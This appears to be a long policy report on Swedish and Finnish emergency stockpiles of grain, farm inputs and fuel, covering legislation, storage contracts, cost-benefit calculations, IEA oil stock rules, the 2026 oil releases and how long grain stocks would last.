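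Gren and her co-authors give no tonnages, but the older studies they list show what kind of crisis people had in mind. A 1966 study estimated that feeding Sweden through a three-year trade blockade would cost about €200 million a year in 2023 prices. A 1973 study of the same blockade estimated €40–110 million, depending partly on the weather. When the Civil Contingencies Agency costed a stock of farm inputs in 2022, it assumed a three-month blockade. The costs are hard to compare because the studies cover different goods and use different methods, but the drop in the assumed length of the blockade is much clearer.

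### How the stores emptied

The state ran the stocks down gradually. The stores had no farm inputs left in 1997 and no food a couple of years later. If a blockade had come between those dates, Swedish farms would have produced less without stored fertiliser, seed and fuel, and the remaining food stocks would have had to cover a larger gap.

The case for closing the stores was mostly about trade. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 and Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, it must have been hard to justify funding for stocks meant to cover a loss of foreign trade. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world has started stockpiling food again* (2026), open trade, diversified supply chains and sophisticated logistics made national stockpiles look unnecessary in most of the world. "Somehow we were the only ones who stuck with these stockpiles", a preparedness specialist at Finland's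 National Emergency Supply Agency told the newspaper.

In the two decades after Sweden closed its stores, no war or blockade cut off its food supply, and the country saved the cost of storage. But closing the stores was only safe if Sweden could rebuild them after the first signs of a new threat and before the crisis began.

### Eleven years from decision to grain

Sweden's parliament decided to resume total defence planning in 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea. *Robust livsmedelsberedskap* (2025), a report from the Royal Swedish Academy of Agriculture and Forestry (KSLA), dates the current work to that decision. Food stocks came much later. Jordbruksverket, the Swedish Board of Agriculture, traces its grain proposal to the government's instructions for 2021, which were to start building up food preparedness together with the Swedish Food Agency and the National Veterinary Institute.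 In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government appointed an inquiry, which delivered its report, *Livsmedelsberedskap för en ny tid* (SOU 2024:8), in January 2024.

The inquiry proposed a broad food preparedness act covering both agricultural stocks and municipalities' responsibility for food supply. After the consultation, the ministry wrote a narrower proposal on stocks alone. In May 2026 the government was still considering the inquiry's proposal for a national food preparedness goal. Sweden therefore passed a law on food stocks before it had formally decided what the food system as a whole should be able to withstand.

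Sweden's new structure for civil preparedness took effect in 2022. It sets out who leads at the national level, in groups of counties, in each county and in each municipality. It also divides society's essential functions into twelve preparedness sectors, including one for food and drinking water. The Food Agency leads that sector, but the Board of Agriculture is responsible for stocks of grain and farm inputs. The Food Agency handles stocks later in the food chain and plans how the grain will get there.

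This division risks one half of the job getting ahead of the other, which seems to have happened in the north. The Board's first grain was in place there by June 2026, but the Food Agency did not start buying a movable mill for the region, which has none, until November, according to Jordbruksaktuellt's *Nästa steg i beredskapsarbetet i norr*.

Sweden committed substantial funding in 2025. In June, all eight parties in parliament agreed to raise defence spending to meet NATO's new target and to borrow up to SEK 300 billion to do so. According to the parliamentary committee report on the government's bill, at most SEK 50 billion of this may go to physical infrastructure and stocks of food and other goods. The 2026 budget package gave civil defence about SEK 12 billion for 2026–2028, and parliament approved SEK 2.1 billion for food and drinking water over the same years, or roughly SEK 200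 per resident. CBS News' *Sweden to set up emergency grain reserves in country's north* gives a figure of SEK 575 million (about $60 million) for the grain reserves.

The government adopted its first national strategy for supply preparedness on 30 July 2026, a month after the stockpiling act took effect. Its 19 priority measures include larger stocks of critical goods and preparations for rationing, price control and requisition. But the strategy places no new general duties on companies, as Mondaq's *Ny nationell strategi växlar upp Sveriges försörjningsberedskap* (2026) notes.

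### What Sweden has ordered and received

The Board of Agriculture must set up stocks of grain and farm inputs in 2026–2028. It plans for 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, which it expects people to need under heightened alert. Callisen (2026) explains in *Etablering av beredskapslager för spannmål* that wartime farming and the grain stocks must together supply this amount.

Any estimate of how many months stored grain would last should therefore take account of the stocks of fertiliser and diesel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person needed 3,000 kilocalories a day and wartime farming supplied 2,400, leaving 600 to come from the grain store. If a lack of fertiliser and diesel then cut farm output to 1,500, the store would have to supply the other 1,500 and would last only 40% as long.

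Callisen, who heads the Board's stockpiling unit, also says the Board wants to spread the stocks across the country, so that people still have food if an attack isolates a region. It plans to buy gradually to avoid disturbing the market. Buying gradually partly addresses the warning from economists in the Irish Times article that many countries stockpiling at once could push up prices and hurt the poorest importers. The Swedish government also expects the build-up to be slow, and Riksdagen's *New act on contingency reserves of food* describes it as gradual and over a longer period.

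The rebuilding began in the northern counties of Norrbotten, Västerbotten, Västernorrland and Jämtland, which depend entirely on grain from southern Sweden and matter to the military plans of both Sweden and NATO. At the end of September 2025 the government changed the Board's instructions so that it could start that year, and the first tender opened on 15 October. Jordbruksaktuellt's *Beredskapslager på plats i norr* reported the first results in June 2026.

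| Reserve | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Grain in the four northern counties | First stocks in place by June 2026; framework agreements with companies in all four counties allow more stocks over eight years |
| Grain in the rest of Sweden | Tender planned for after the summer of 2026 |
| Farm inputs | Tender planned, with mineral fertiliser first |
| Freeze-dried meals in the northern counties | Framework agreements with five suppliers |

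The June announcement did not include tonnages, so outsiders cannot work out how many months the northern stocks would last. A framework agreement is also weaker evidence of a reserve than a full silo, because it only sets the terms for the state to order goods later.

The freeze-dried meals keep for up to 25 years, and the Food Agency chose them because they are easy to prepare and can reach a northern community quickly, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska vi lagra frystorkad mat i Norrland*. Because they last so long, they don't have to be sold and replaced every year, unlike the grain.

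### The stockpiling act

The act took effect on 1 July 2026, as the government had proposed in February. The parliamentary committee backed it on 19 May, and no party put forward an alternative. The only formal reservation, from the Left Party and the Greens, concerned the link between food preparedness and sustainability.

The text changed slightly before parliament passed it. The Council on Legislation, which reviews bills before they reach parliament, examined the government's draft on 3 March and commented on the sections about what the state should store and who should own it. The draft required only that the state own the goods, and the final version adds that the responsible agency must acquire them. Parliament also passed a tidier version of the rules on creditors, with the same substance.

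The act lets the government decide what to store, how much and where. It requires stocks to exist, but the text in Svensk författningssamling sets no minimum quantity or number of months of supply. A future government could therefore shrink the stocks without asking parliament to change the law.

The rules on release are somewhat looser than the Board of Agriculture (Jordbruksverket) wanted. *En robust livsmedelsförsörjning i krig och kris*, its report on farm inputs, argued that senior politicians should decide on any release, and only after every other way of dealing with the shortage had failed. The act gives the decision to the government but does not require ministers to try everything else first. In war or danger of war, they do not need to show that food is short. This is probably an advantage in a sudden breakdown, when proving that the market cannot cope might take longer than people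 can wait.

### How a turnover contract works

Most of the new reserve will be turnover stock at private companies. The arrangement works like this:

1. The Board of Agriculture signs a contract with a company that already handles grain. It fixes how much wheat must always be available, and where.
2. The state buys that quantity from the company and owns it from then on.
3. The company rotates the wheat through its business, and the state pays it to do this. The state's ownership passes to each new batch.
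4. The company reports on the stock if the government or an agency has issued rules that require it. The Board can order a company to comply, under threat of a fine.
5. The company hands over the wheat if the government orders a release.

The state pays for the wheat once and for the service continuously.

Under ordinary Swedish law, a buyer who leaves goods with the seller can lose them to the seller's creditors if the seller goes bankrupt. The act removes this risk for emergency stocks. For example, if a miller goes bankrupt while holding 1,000 tonnes for the state in a bin containing 4,000 tonnes, and the contract names the bin, the state takes its 1,000 tonnes and the creditors get the rest.

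If the miller has broken the contract and the bin holds only 700 of the 1,000 tonnes, the state can take those 700. In peacetime it would presumably have to claim the value of the other 300 like any other creditor. Under heightened alert, or when the conditions for a release exist, the state comes before the creditors for any wheat that the miller owns and has in his possession, up to the full 1,000 tonnes, so it could take the missing 300 from another of his stores. Wheat that farmers own and have left with him is exempt.

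These rules also cover contracts that the Board signed after 1 January 2026, before the act existed. The Board could therefore build up the northern stocks without waiting for parliament.

### Why the north may need another model

Companies keep a turnover stock fresh by selling old grain and replacing it, so the amount they trade limits the size of the stock. Northern Sweden has little grain trade. Jordbruksverket's *Mat i hela landet oavsett vad som händer* describes short growing seasons, long distances and few farmers there, and Callisen adds that there are few companies and few buildings meant for grain. If the region needs more grain than its companies can turn over, someone else has to replace the rest as it ages.

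The Board has therefore kept open the option of the state both owning and rotating some of the northern grain. The state would have to find a store, check the quality, sell the old wheat and bring in new wheat over long distances, which costs more per tonne. But the stock would keep rotating even if the local grain firm closed, and it could be larger than local trade allows.

Enough companies came forward for the Board to start with ordinary turnover contracts. Saranda Daka, who works on the Board's stocks, said in June that this had not been certain in the four counties. The companies may not be able to hold all the grain the region needs, and without tonnages we cannot tell how much would be left for the state to rotate.

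### What farm-input stocks cost and what they are worth

Gren and her co-authors calculated the value of stocks of nitrogen fertiliser, seed, protein feed, pesticides and diesel. They assumed a crisis that halves the supply of one input, as trade disruption did in the Second World War, and a stock that replaces all of the missing half.

The study estimated the benefit from what farmers would pay. When an input becomes scarce, farmers compete for what is left and its price rises. The study used published estimates of how demand responds to price to draw the demand curve. Nitrogen fertiliser normally cost €1.31 per kilogram in 2023. With supply cut by half, to 92,000 tonnes, the price would rise to €3.45. The 92,000 tonnes in the reserve are therefore worth between €1.31 and €3.45 per kilogram to farmers, or €2.38 on average, which comes to about €220 million. Storing them costs about €100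 per tonne per year, which the study puts at €10 million in total.

| Input | Yearly storage cost | Sellers' gain or loss on release | Farmers' gain on release | Net value if the crisis comes the year after build-up | Years until net value reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertiliser | €10m | −€80m | €301m | €211m | 15 |
| Seed | €5m | −€48m | €143m | €91m | 13 |
| Protein feed | €27m | −€265m | €794m | €502m | 13 |
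| Pesticides | €3m | €4m | €81m | €82m | 19 |
| Diesel | €23m | not calculated | €617m | €593m | 17 |

The last column reflects the basic problem with any reserve, which is that the cost recurs every year while the benefit comes only in a crisis. If *B* is the benefit of a release, *c* the yearly storage cost and *r* the discount rate, here 3%, the net value of a stock used after *T* years is

*B* / (1 + *r*)^*T* − the sum of *c* / (1 + *r*)^*t* for *t* = 0 to *T* − 1

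The later the crisis comes, the smaller the first term and the larger the second. With the rounded figures in the table, this formula gives periods one to three years longer than the published ones, so the last column is approximate.

Fifteen quiet years are not a reason for a government to sell its fertiliser stock, because selling doesn't recover the money already spent on storing it. The decision depends on next year's storage cost and next year's chance of a crisis. Storage pays for itself if the yearly probability of a crisis is higher than *c*/*B*, which is 10/221, or 4.5%, for fertiliser. This threshold ranges from 3.5% for pesticides to 5.3% for seed, or about one crisis every 19 to 28 years.

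Those thresholds are almost certainly too high for society as a whole. The study counts the profits of farmers and sellers but leaves out the value of having enough to eat, which is the reason for keeping the stocks. It is harder to tell whether other simplifications raise or lower the thresholds. The calculation treats each input separately, although a farmer without diesel has less use for fertiliser. It also applies demand estimates from normal times to a crisis in which prices rise by at least 167%. When Gren and her co-authors raised and lowered the assumed price response by half, the net value of the diesel stock ranged from €388 million to €1,210 million. Changing the storage cost by half made little difference.

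The sellers' column shows that sellers of fertiliser, seed and feed lose money when the state releases its stocks, because the release lowers prices. This happens even though the study assumes that they keep the income from selling the released goods. For fertiliser, the loss is about a quarter of their revenue. This matters for turnover contracts, because the companies best placed to store fertiliser for the state would be better off if the state never used it.

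State ownership helps because whoever holds the stock has no say in its release. Gren and her co-authors also tested a compromise in which the state releases only part of the stock and uses the income from selling it to compensate the sellers. For fertiliser, the state could release enough to replace 78% of the missing supply, and the net value would fall only from €211 million to €200 million. Farmers would still pay more than before the crisis, and some of that increase might be passed on to food prices.

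### Who pays before a crisis

Private companies have their own reasons to keep preparedness low. The Swedish Defence University's *How Sweden's food preparedness can be strengthened* (September 2026) presents a study by the researchers Bozzo, Persson and Becker, a joint project with Lund University. In early 2025 they interviewed 31 people from public authorities, farms, food companies, suppliers, academia and voluntary organisations. The study describes a market problem, because a firm that pays for a larger store or a spare production line bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to society. It also describes a governance problem, because responsibility for preparedness is spread over many actors and policy areas.

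The researchers conclude that stockpiles and higher self-sufficiency are not enough. They recommend seven practices that cover how the actors understand risks, how they coordinate goals and time horizons, and how they share resources, costs and responsibilities. Their more concrete suggestions include minimum requirements for resilience, joint public and private stockpiling, and models for sharing costs. The framework comes from interviews, and nobody has yet tested whether a country that follows it does better in a crisis.

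A more encouraging finding is that companies can adapt quickly once a crisis has begun. Becker thinks the main difficulty is getting anyone to pay beforehand.

### Why an unused reserve disappears

Sweden gave up its Cold War stocks because the state no longer wanted them, not because the grain got damp or the pumps rusted. In the terms used earlier, a reserve that no longer exists is unusable all of the time, and good maintenance cannot prevent this kind of loss.

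At the storage costs in the table, holding all five inputs would cost €68 million a year, or about €1.9 billion from 1997 to 2025. That is more than the roughly €1.5 billion that the stocks would be worth to farmers and sellers in a single crisis. The estimate is crude, because the study's figures were not designed to be added up and the old stocks were different. Still, it illustrates the financial pressure to close the stores in the 1990s, and closing them may have saved money.

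The time Sweden has needed to rebuild its reserves is the stronger evidence against giving them up. Eleven years passed between the revival of total defence and the first northern grain, and a nationwide reserve is still some way off. The wheat itself took only about eight months from tender to store. Before that, Sweden needed an inquiry, a consultation, a storage model and funding, and it wrote a new law alongside the first purchases. The Board of Agriculture created its department for crisis preparedness and civil defence, which includes the stockpiling unit, on 1 September 2025, and was still recruiting staff for the unit during the first tender. A country might have time for all this if a threat grew over a decade, but not if an AI-run economy failed suddenly.

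The new system is probably more durable in some ways, because it uses existing buildings, companies earn money from it, and all the parties in parliament supported the funding. The public is strongly in favour too. In a survey that the food industry's association commissioned in spring 2025, 98% of Swedes called robust domestic food production important, but only one in six thought politicians took food preparedness seriously (Livsmedelsföretagen, *Hur stark är Sveriges livsmedelsberedskap?*, 2026). The association has an interest in such results, and the survey took place while Russia was at war with Ukraine, so it is weak evidence of what voters will think after fifteen calm years.

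In other ways the new reserve may be easier to close than the old one. The state could sell its wheat to the companies that already hold it and let the contracts expire, without having to empty or demolish any depots. The cross-party agreement relies on temporary borrowing, and the food money covers only 2026–2028, although the northern framework agreements run for eight years. From 2029 the storage payments will need new funding and will have to compete with other spending in the budget. Finland's reserves have a regular, dedicated income from a fee on energy, but the Swedish act has no equivalent.

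## Fuel reserves

Most rich countries have agreed by treaty to hold a minimum stock of oil. The other reserves depend on fuel, since grain and medicines travel by lorry and the next harvest needs diesel. But the treaty measures stocks against a country's imports, so meeting the minimum does little to show whether diesel would reach tractors if the economy broke down.

### Ninety days of net imports

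Governments founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis, and it now has 32 members. Its founding agreement requires each member to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports and to be ready to act with the others in a severe disruption, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. Net exporters have no minimum.

The IEA calculates a country's days of cover in four steps:

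1. Take last year's net imports of crude oil and similar raw products, and deduct 4% for naphtha, a product that goes mainly to the chemical industry.
2. Add net imports of refined products, multiplied by 1.065 to convert them into crude. Leave out naphtha and fuel for ships on international voyages.
3. Divide the sum by the number of days in the year.
4. Convert the country's stocks in the same way, deduct 10% for oil that is unavailable, such as the residue at the bottom of tanks, and divide by the daily figure from step 3.

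Suppose a country imports 9 million tonnes of crude and 1 million tonnes of refined products a year. That counts as 9 × 0.96 + 1 × 1.065 = 9.705 million tonnes, or about 26,600 tonnes a day. Its tanks contain 1.5 million tonnes of crude and 1.2 million tonnes of products:

0.9 × (1.5 × 0.96 + 1.2 × 1.065) = 2.446 million tonnes

The country's 1.2 million tonnes of oil products equal 92 days of net imports, so it meets the IEA's 90-day rule. The IEA also allows members to count only the main products (petrol, heavy fuel oil and middle distillates such as diesel) and multiply them by 1.25. If those make up 1.1 million tonnes of the total, the same stock counts as 95 days.

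A reserve equal to 90 days of net imports covers about 90 days of consumption only if a country imports all its oil. A country that produces 40% of its oil at home would need to hold only 54 days of consumption (0.6 × 90). *Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2009) reduces this shortfall by requiring stocks equal to 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater. The consumption requirement is greater when net imports are below about 68% of consumption (61 ÷ 90).

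The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Topical questions and answers about security of supply* (2022) describes the international requirement as 90 days of normal consumption. That is roughly accurate for Finland, which imports its crude. But the rule allows countries to count commercial stocks, some of which companies need for daily business. It also counts crude and refined products together, so a country could meet it with very little diesel.

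### State tanks, company tanks and tickets

Governments can own emergency oil stocks, require companies to hold them, or give the job to an agency. In EU law, such an agency is a *central stockholding entity*, which has the power to buy, keep and sell oil stocks. A company required to hold stocks can pay the agency or another company to hold them on its behalf.

The directive allows the oil to be stored anywhere in the EU if it is physically accessible, meaning that arrangements exist to locate and transport it in time to relieve a shortage. Officials must be able to verify the stocks at any time, even when they are stored in the same tank as commercial oil. These are good rules for a blockade, but the directive's definition of accessibility does not mention power cuts.

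Some countries also use *tickets*, contracts under which a refiner with spare oil reserves some for a buyer, usually for three months, and the buyer may take it in a crisis. The refiner cannot count the same oil towards its own reserve obligation. Tickets save the cost of building tanks, but the oil may be in another country, and to use it someone must reach the seller, pay and arrange a ship.

The way a government releases oil also depends on who holds it. A government can sell its own stock, but when companies are obliged to hold the stock, it usually just lowers the amount they must keep. This allows companies to sell the difference but does not require them to, though high prices give them a reason to do so. If payments had stopped, a company might reasonably keep the oil, and the government would need powers to order deliveries.

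### Finland's five months

Finland's fuel stock target was five months of normal consumption until 2024, when the government changed it to the amount needed for five months in a crisis. The older target covered imported fuels, and Finland met it with fuel companies' compulsory stocks and the state's own stocks. Companies' commercial stocks did not count towards this target, whereas the IEA counts them towards its 90-day requirement.

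Peat and wood are domestic fuels, so a target for imported fuels leaves them out, but a heating plant that can burn them frees up oil for engines. The National Emergency Supply Agency accepts that Finland may have to fall back on fossil fuels or peat in a crisis, despite its climate goals. Wood is harder to use in transport than in heating. Many Nordic vehicles ran on wood gas during the Second World War, but a modern tractor would need a gasifier and a rebuilt fuel system.

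Finland had to replace Russian pipeline gas quickly when deliveries stopped in May 2022. About 35% of the country's gas went to energy production, where other fuels could largely replace it, and some energy companies had already switched. More gas came through the pipeline from Estonia, and the state planned a floating import terminal for the winter. Switching from gas to oil uses up the oil reserve faster, so a national plan has to consider both fuels together.

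### From the store to the tractor

Suppose the state releases crude oil, and a farmer needs diesel. The table lists what each step normally requires.

| Step | Electricity | Software | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude leaves the store | Pumps | Stock records | Refiner buys the crude |
| Refinery turns it into diesel | Pumps, compressors, controls | Continuous process control | Wages, chemicals, power |
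| Ship, train or pipeline takes it to a depot | Pumps, signals, often the train itself | Booking and scheduling | Freight |
| Depot loads a tanker lorry | Loading pumps and meters | Driver's access card, order, tax record | Customer's account |
| Lorry drives to the customer | None | Route and delivery list | Haulage |
| Filling station sells the fuel | Pumps | Pump controls, card terminal | Card or cash |
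| Farmer fills the tractor from a farm tank | Small pump, or none with a hand pump | None | Invoice |

Refining is the hardest step to run by hand. Operators control temperatures and pressures throughout the refinery by computer, and a restart after a sudden stop can take days or weeks. Finland has only one large crude refinery, Neste's, so if it failed, the country could not refine its crude at home.

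Finished diesel does not need the first two steps, and delivering it by lorry straight to a farm tank avoids the filling station too. The depot is then the main obstacle, which a generator, a printed customer list and permission to load on credit would mostly remove. Filling stations would need their own generators.

Transport can fail without any of these systems breaking down. Blick's *La Confédération libère encore du diesel de ses réserves* (2026) reports that the Swiss government let companies take 80,000 cubic metres of diesel, or 6.5% of the country's compulsory diesel stocks, because the Rhine was too low for normal shipping, the railways were full and refineries had delivery problems. The reserve was useful because the diesel was already refined and in the country.

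### How long fuel keeps

Crude oil can stay usable for decades in a sealed cavern, although sludge settles at the bottom. Petrol spoils soonest because its lighter parts evaporate and the rest slowly forms gum. A common rule of thumb is that it lasts six months to a year. Diesel lasts about a year in an ordinary tank and perhaps several years in a large, cool one kept free of water. Microbes grow where water meets the fuel, and blended biodiesel tends to shorten its life. In the north, summer diesel can also turn waxy in hard frost and clog filters.

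The EU directive allows the volume of state and agency stocks to vary while their holders replace old fuel, adapt to new product specifications or change storage contracts. Companies usually replace old fuel through normal trade, but only as fast as they sell it. If a company held five months' worth of petrol sales, and electric cars halved those sales without reducing its obligation, its petrol would be up to ten months old when sold, close to the end of its storage life. In a long breakdown, trade would not renew the stock, so it would make sense to use petrol before other fuels wherever engines allow it.

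### The 2026 releases

The war in the Middle East that began on 28 February 2026 led to the largest release of oil reserves so far. Exports of crude and oil products through the Strait of Hormuz fell below 10% of their pre-war level. On 11 March the IEA (2026) announced that its members would release 400 million barrels. Members held over 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million under government obligation. Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026) compares the release with that of 183 million barrels in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

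The pledges soon reached 426 million barrels, according to a provisional country table from the IEA (2026). About 28 million of these were extra production in Canada and Mexico, not stocks.

| Country | Pledge, million barrels | Source of the oil | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | State stocks | Crude |
| Japan | 79.8 | State stocks and company obligations | Two-thirds crude |
| Germany | 19.5 | State or agency stocks | Not yet known |
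| United Kingdom | 14.0 | Company obligations | Mostly products |
| Sweden | 2.1 | Company obligations | Products |
| Finland | 1.8 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Denmark | 1.2 | State or agency stocks | Products |

The decision took 11 days from the start of the war, but delivery took much longer. The IEA (2026) said that members in Asia and Oceania would make oil available at once, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of March. European countries had by then committed about 107 million barrels, 68% of it refined products. They had released 63 million barrels by July, according to S&P Global.

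IEA members had released about 325 million barrels by 7 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). That is an average of 1.5 million barrels a day since the decision. World oil supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), so the releases covered roughly a fifth of the drop. Lower consumption covered much more, with demand 5 million barrels a day below the previous year's level in the second quarter and 3.8 million below it in the third.

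By autumn the most serious shortage was of diesel. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reported that the IEA's members agreed in October to release more than 20 million barrels of it as soon as possible. In November they planned to release oil at about twice the pace of September and October. Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* put total releases at 349 million barrels, with 71 million more due by the end of February 2027. Only about 15 million of those 71 million barrels would be diesel, nearly all from French and German public stocks.

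These releases used up a large part of the American reserve. It held 270.5 million barrels on 27 November, its lowest level since 1982, according to UA.News' *US oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1982*. That was 38% of its authorised capacity. IEA governments together still had about 1.1 billion barrels of public stocks in early October, including more than 200 million barrels of diesel.

Finland's own supply was never in much danger. In April, the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* (2026) reported that the country's crude came from the North Sea and that the Neste refinery could make far more fuel than Finland needs. Compulsory and state stocks held at least five months' supply. The agency expected higher prices and warned that a longer war could cause shortages of some raw materials. In November, diesel cost about €2.50 a litre, 50.6% more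 than a year earlier, according to Tilastokeskus' *Kevyen polttoöljyn ja bensiinin keskihinnat laskivat marraskuussa 2026* (2026).

Finland's pledge was therefore a contribution to the world market. It amounted to about 50 litres per resident, roughly one tankful for a car. Similarly, the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities called Denmark's supply stable while announcing a release at the IEA's request (*Denmark releases oil from the Danish emergency reserves*, 2026). Releasing oil to help other countries can therefore leave a country with less for a later crisis of its own.

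### What kept working in 2026

In 2026, prices mostly determined who got the fuel. Traders bought the released oil, refiners processed it, and motorists who could not afford the fuel drove less. Термінал's *Бельгія вирішила вивільнити 35 тис. тонн дизельного пального зі стратегічних резервів* (2026) reports that Belgium released 35,000 tonnes of diesel without lowering retail prices. Distributing fuel by price is reasonable when people can pay and the aim is to increase total supply, but it cannot get diesel to a hospital if the payment system is down.

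Refineries also kept running, processing 81.3 million barrels a day in October. Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026) gives an expected fall of 2.2 million barrels a day for 2026, or less than 3%. This small loss, along with fewer exports of refined fuel from the Gulf, contributed to a diesel shortage that lasted after crude had begun to recover. According to The Tribune's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026* (2026), the price of North Sea crude fell by about 32% from its October peak, while European diesel fell by only 11% and remained 77% above its pre-war price.

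The data systems also worked, since governments could publish weekly stock figures and adjust their releases. The crisis seriously tested whether countries would honour their pledges and could get large volumes out of storage, but not whether a depot could load lorries by hand or officials could ration diesel on paper. A blocked strait does very little to stop a European fuel depot from working, so this is close to the best case for a reserve.

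The European Commission (2026) has begun revising the oil stocks directive in response to the crisis. S&P Global reports a call for EU countries to hold more refined products and less crude. This would also help if an AI-run economy failed, because refined products can be used without a working refinery, though they need to be rotated more often than crude.

### Which uses come first

The purpose of Finland's stocks is to keep operators that are critical to society running. If the aim is to keep farming, food transport and hospitals going, one workable order would be:

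| Priority | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot generators and tanker lorries | Without them nobody else gets fuel |
| 2 | Generators for hospitals and water supply, ambulances, fire engines | People can die within hours, and the quantities are small |
| 3 | Lorries carrying food, grain, milk and medicines | Shops and wards usually hold only days of supply |
| 4 | Tractors, harvesters and grain dryers | The work can wait for most of the year, but not at sowing or harvest |
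| 5 | Other freight, commuting and private cars | People can postpone or share many journeys |

Homes heated only by oil belong in the second group during a Finnish winter and near the bottom in July. In wartime, the armed forces would also need fuel, and Finland's stock target already includes their needs. S&P Global also notes calls to keep military stocks separate from civilian ones, which would at least avoid counting the same fuel twice.

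A strict ranking works worst for farming. If officials supply the higher-ranked groups first each week, the tanks could be empty when sowing begins in May, and less grain would be harvested in autumn. Officials would have to set aside diesel for spring and harvest work at the start of the crisis and move it to farm tanks early. The earlier Swedish calculation supports this, because diesel was worth more than any other farm input in the study.

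### What electrification changes

Electrification makes an oil shortage easier to survive. Finland's power production is largely independent of fossil fuels, as the National Emergency Supply Agency pointed out in April, so an electric van can keep delivering bread while the Strait of Hormuz is closed. Every vehicle that stops using diesel also leaves more of the reserve for tractors.

In a power cut, electrification has the opposite effect. Electric vans stop once their batteries are empty, and hospitals, waterworks and mills all need diesel for their generators at the same time. A hospital with an average load of one megawatt burns roughly 7,000 litres a day, so a 40,000-litre lorry load would last it less than six days. Diesel cannot replace the whole grid, however. Finland uses roughly 80 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and even with enough generators, its entire 2026 pledge of 1.8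 million barrels would meet that demand for only four or five days.

Stock rules based on net imports do not account for changes in emergency need. As electric vehicles reduce oil imports, 90 days of net imports becomes a smaller quantity of oil. A country whose imports fell by 40% could legally cut its stock by about the same proportion, even though its emergency need for generator fuel might have grown. Finland bases its target on crisis-time need, which can avoid this problem, but only if planners assume that the grid may fail. Ordinary fuel sales also pay for the depots, tanker lorries and drivers that would deliver the reserve, so a country that sells little diesel will eventually have to pay to keep them.

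## Grain and food reserves

Finland's state grain stock covers nine months of normal consumption, but it would feed the population for only about ten weeks if people had nothing else to eat. How long it would last in a crisis depends on how much other food still arrives. In a long breakdown, mills, dryers and the next harvest would matter at least as much as the size of the stock.

### How Finland's stock grew to nine months

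Until 2022 Finland held about six months' worth of grain for human consumption, the minimum set in the government's objectives. In December of that year the National Emergency Supply Agency decided to buy about 2.5 months' worth more. It did so because it expected the security situation to remain difficult for several years, and because a poor harvest in 2021 and strong exports had reduced Finland's commercial stocks to their lowest level in over a decade (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2022).

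Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency bought additional grain for its emergency stockpiles in weekly tenders from late January to March 2023. Sellers were plentiful and prices were falling, so it bought about three months' worth, 64% oats and 36% wheat, according to its *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023). Most of this grain would otherwise have been exported, so the purchase did not compete with Finnish mills. An exporting country can fill a reserve quickly after a good harvest, but the same purchase would have been much harder a year earlier.

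The extra three months are the least secure part of the stock. In 2025 the agency planned to cut the stock back to six months to save money, and the opposition Centre Party attacked the plan during question time in the Finnish parliament. The minister of economic affairs replied that the government would review the level if the situation required it, MTV Uutiset reported. In April 2026 the stock was still at nine months, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency (2026).

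The grain that food companies rotate for the state does not have to be Finnish. Koskiahde (2026), in *Varmuusvarastojen ylläpitäjiltä ei vaadita viljan kotimaisuutta*, quotes Max Schulman of the farmers' union MTK, who says the contract terms date from a time when Finnish farms could not always fill the reserves and wants the agency to update them.

About 2% of the stock was foreign in September 2026, according to a report by the broadcaster Yle that Lehojärvi (2026) summarised in the newspaper *Maaseudun Tulevaisuus*. The minister responsible, Sakari Puisto, explained that some companies may need to import grain briefly in August and September, when stores are at their lowest before the new harvest is available. The dispute was about rye, of which Finland uses about 80 million kg a year. MTK's *Puinnit etenevät sateiden lomassa* (2026) put the year's crop at only 66 million kg, with old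 stocks and imports making up the difference.

The quantity is small, but it points to a weakness in rotation. If a company sells its old rye in August and the ship carrying the replacement does not come, its reserve will be short. Requiring companies to buy new grain before selling the old would prevent this, but they would need more storage space.

### Nine months or ten weeks

The reserve's tonnage is secret, so any estimate of how much food it would provide has to start from normal consumption. A round figure of 80 kg of grain per person per year fits the trade data. Farms sold 246 million kg of bread wheat in 2025, according to *Cereals purchased, used and stockpiled, Q4 2025 and year 2025* (2026) by Luke, Finland's natural resources institute. Adding 80 million kg of rye gives about 58 kg for each of Finland's 5.6 million people, not counting oats and barley.

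A kilogram of grain contains about 3,400 kilocalories. At the Swedish planning figure of 3,000 a day, nine months of grain for one person comes to:

- 80 × 9/12 = 60 kg
- 60 × 3,400 = 204,000 kilocalories
- 204,000 ÷ 3,000 = 68 days

The same 60 kg, spread over nine months, provides about 750 kilocalories a day, a quarter of what a person needs. The nine-month figure is how long the stock can replace the grain in an otherwise normal diet. That is the right measure for a failed harvest or a blockade that leaves people with milk, meat, potatoes and cooking fat.

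If other food supplies *F* kilocalories a day, the stock lasts 204,000 ÷ (3,000 − *F*) days.

| Other food, kcal per person per day | Needed from grain | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,250 | 750 | 272 days |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 136 days |
| 750 | 2,250 | 91 days |
| 0 | 3,000 | 68 days |

Losing half of all other food would therefore cut the nine months to about four, since people would have to make up the difference with grain. The lower rows apply if dairies, slaughterhouses and imports all stop. Cutting rations to 2,000 kilocalories a day would stretch the stock to 102 days if there were nothing else to eat, but people would lose weight, and grain alone lacks several vitamins.

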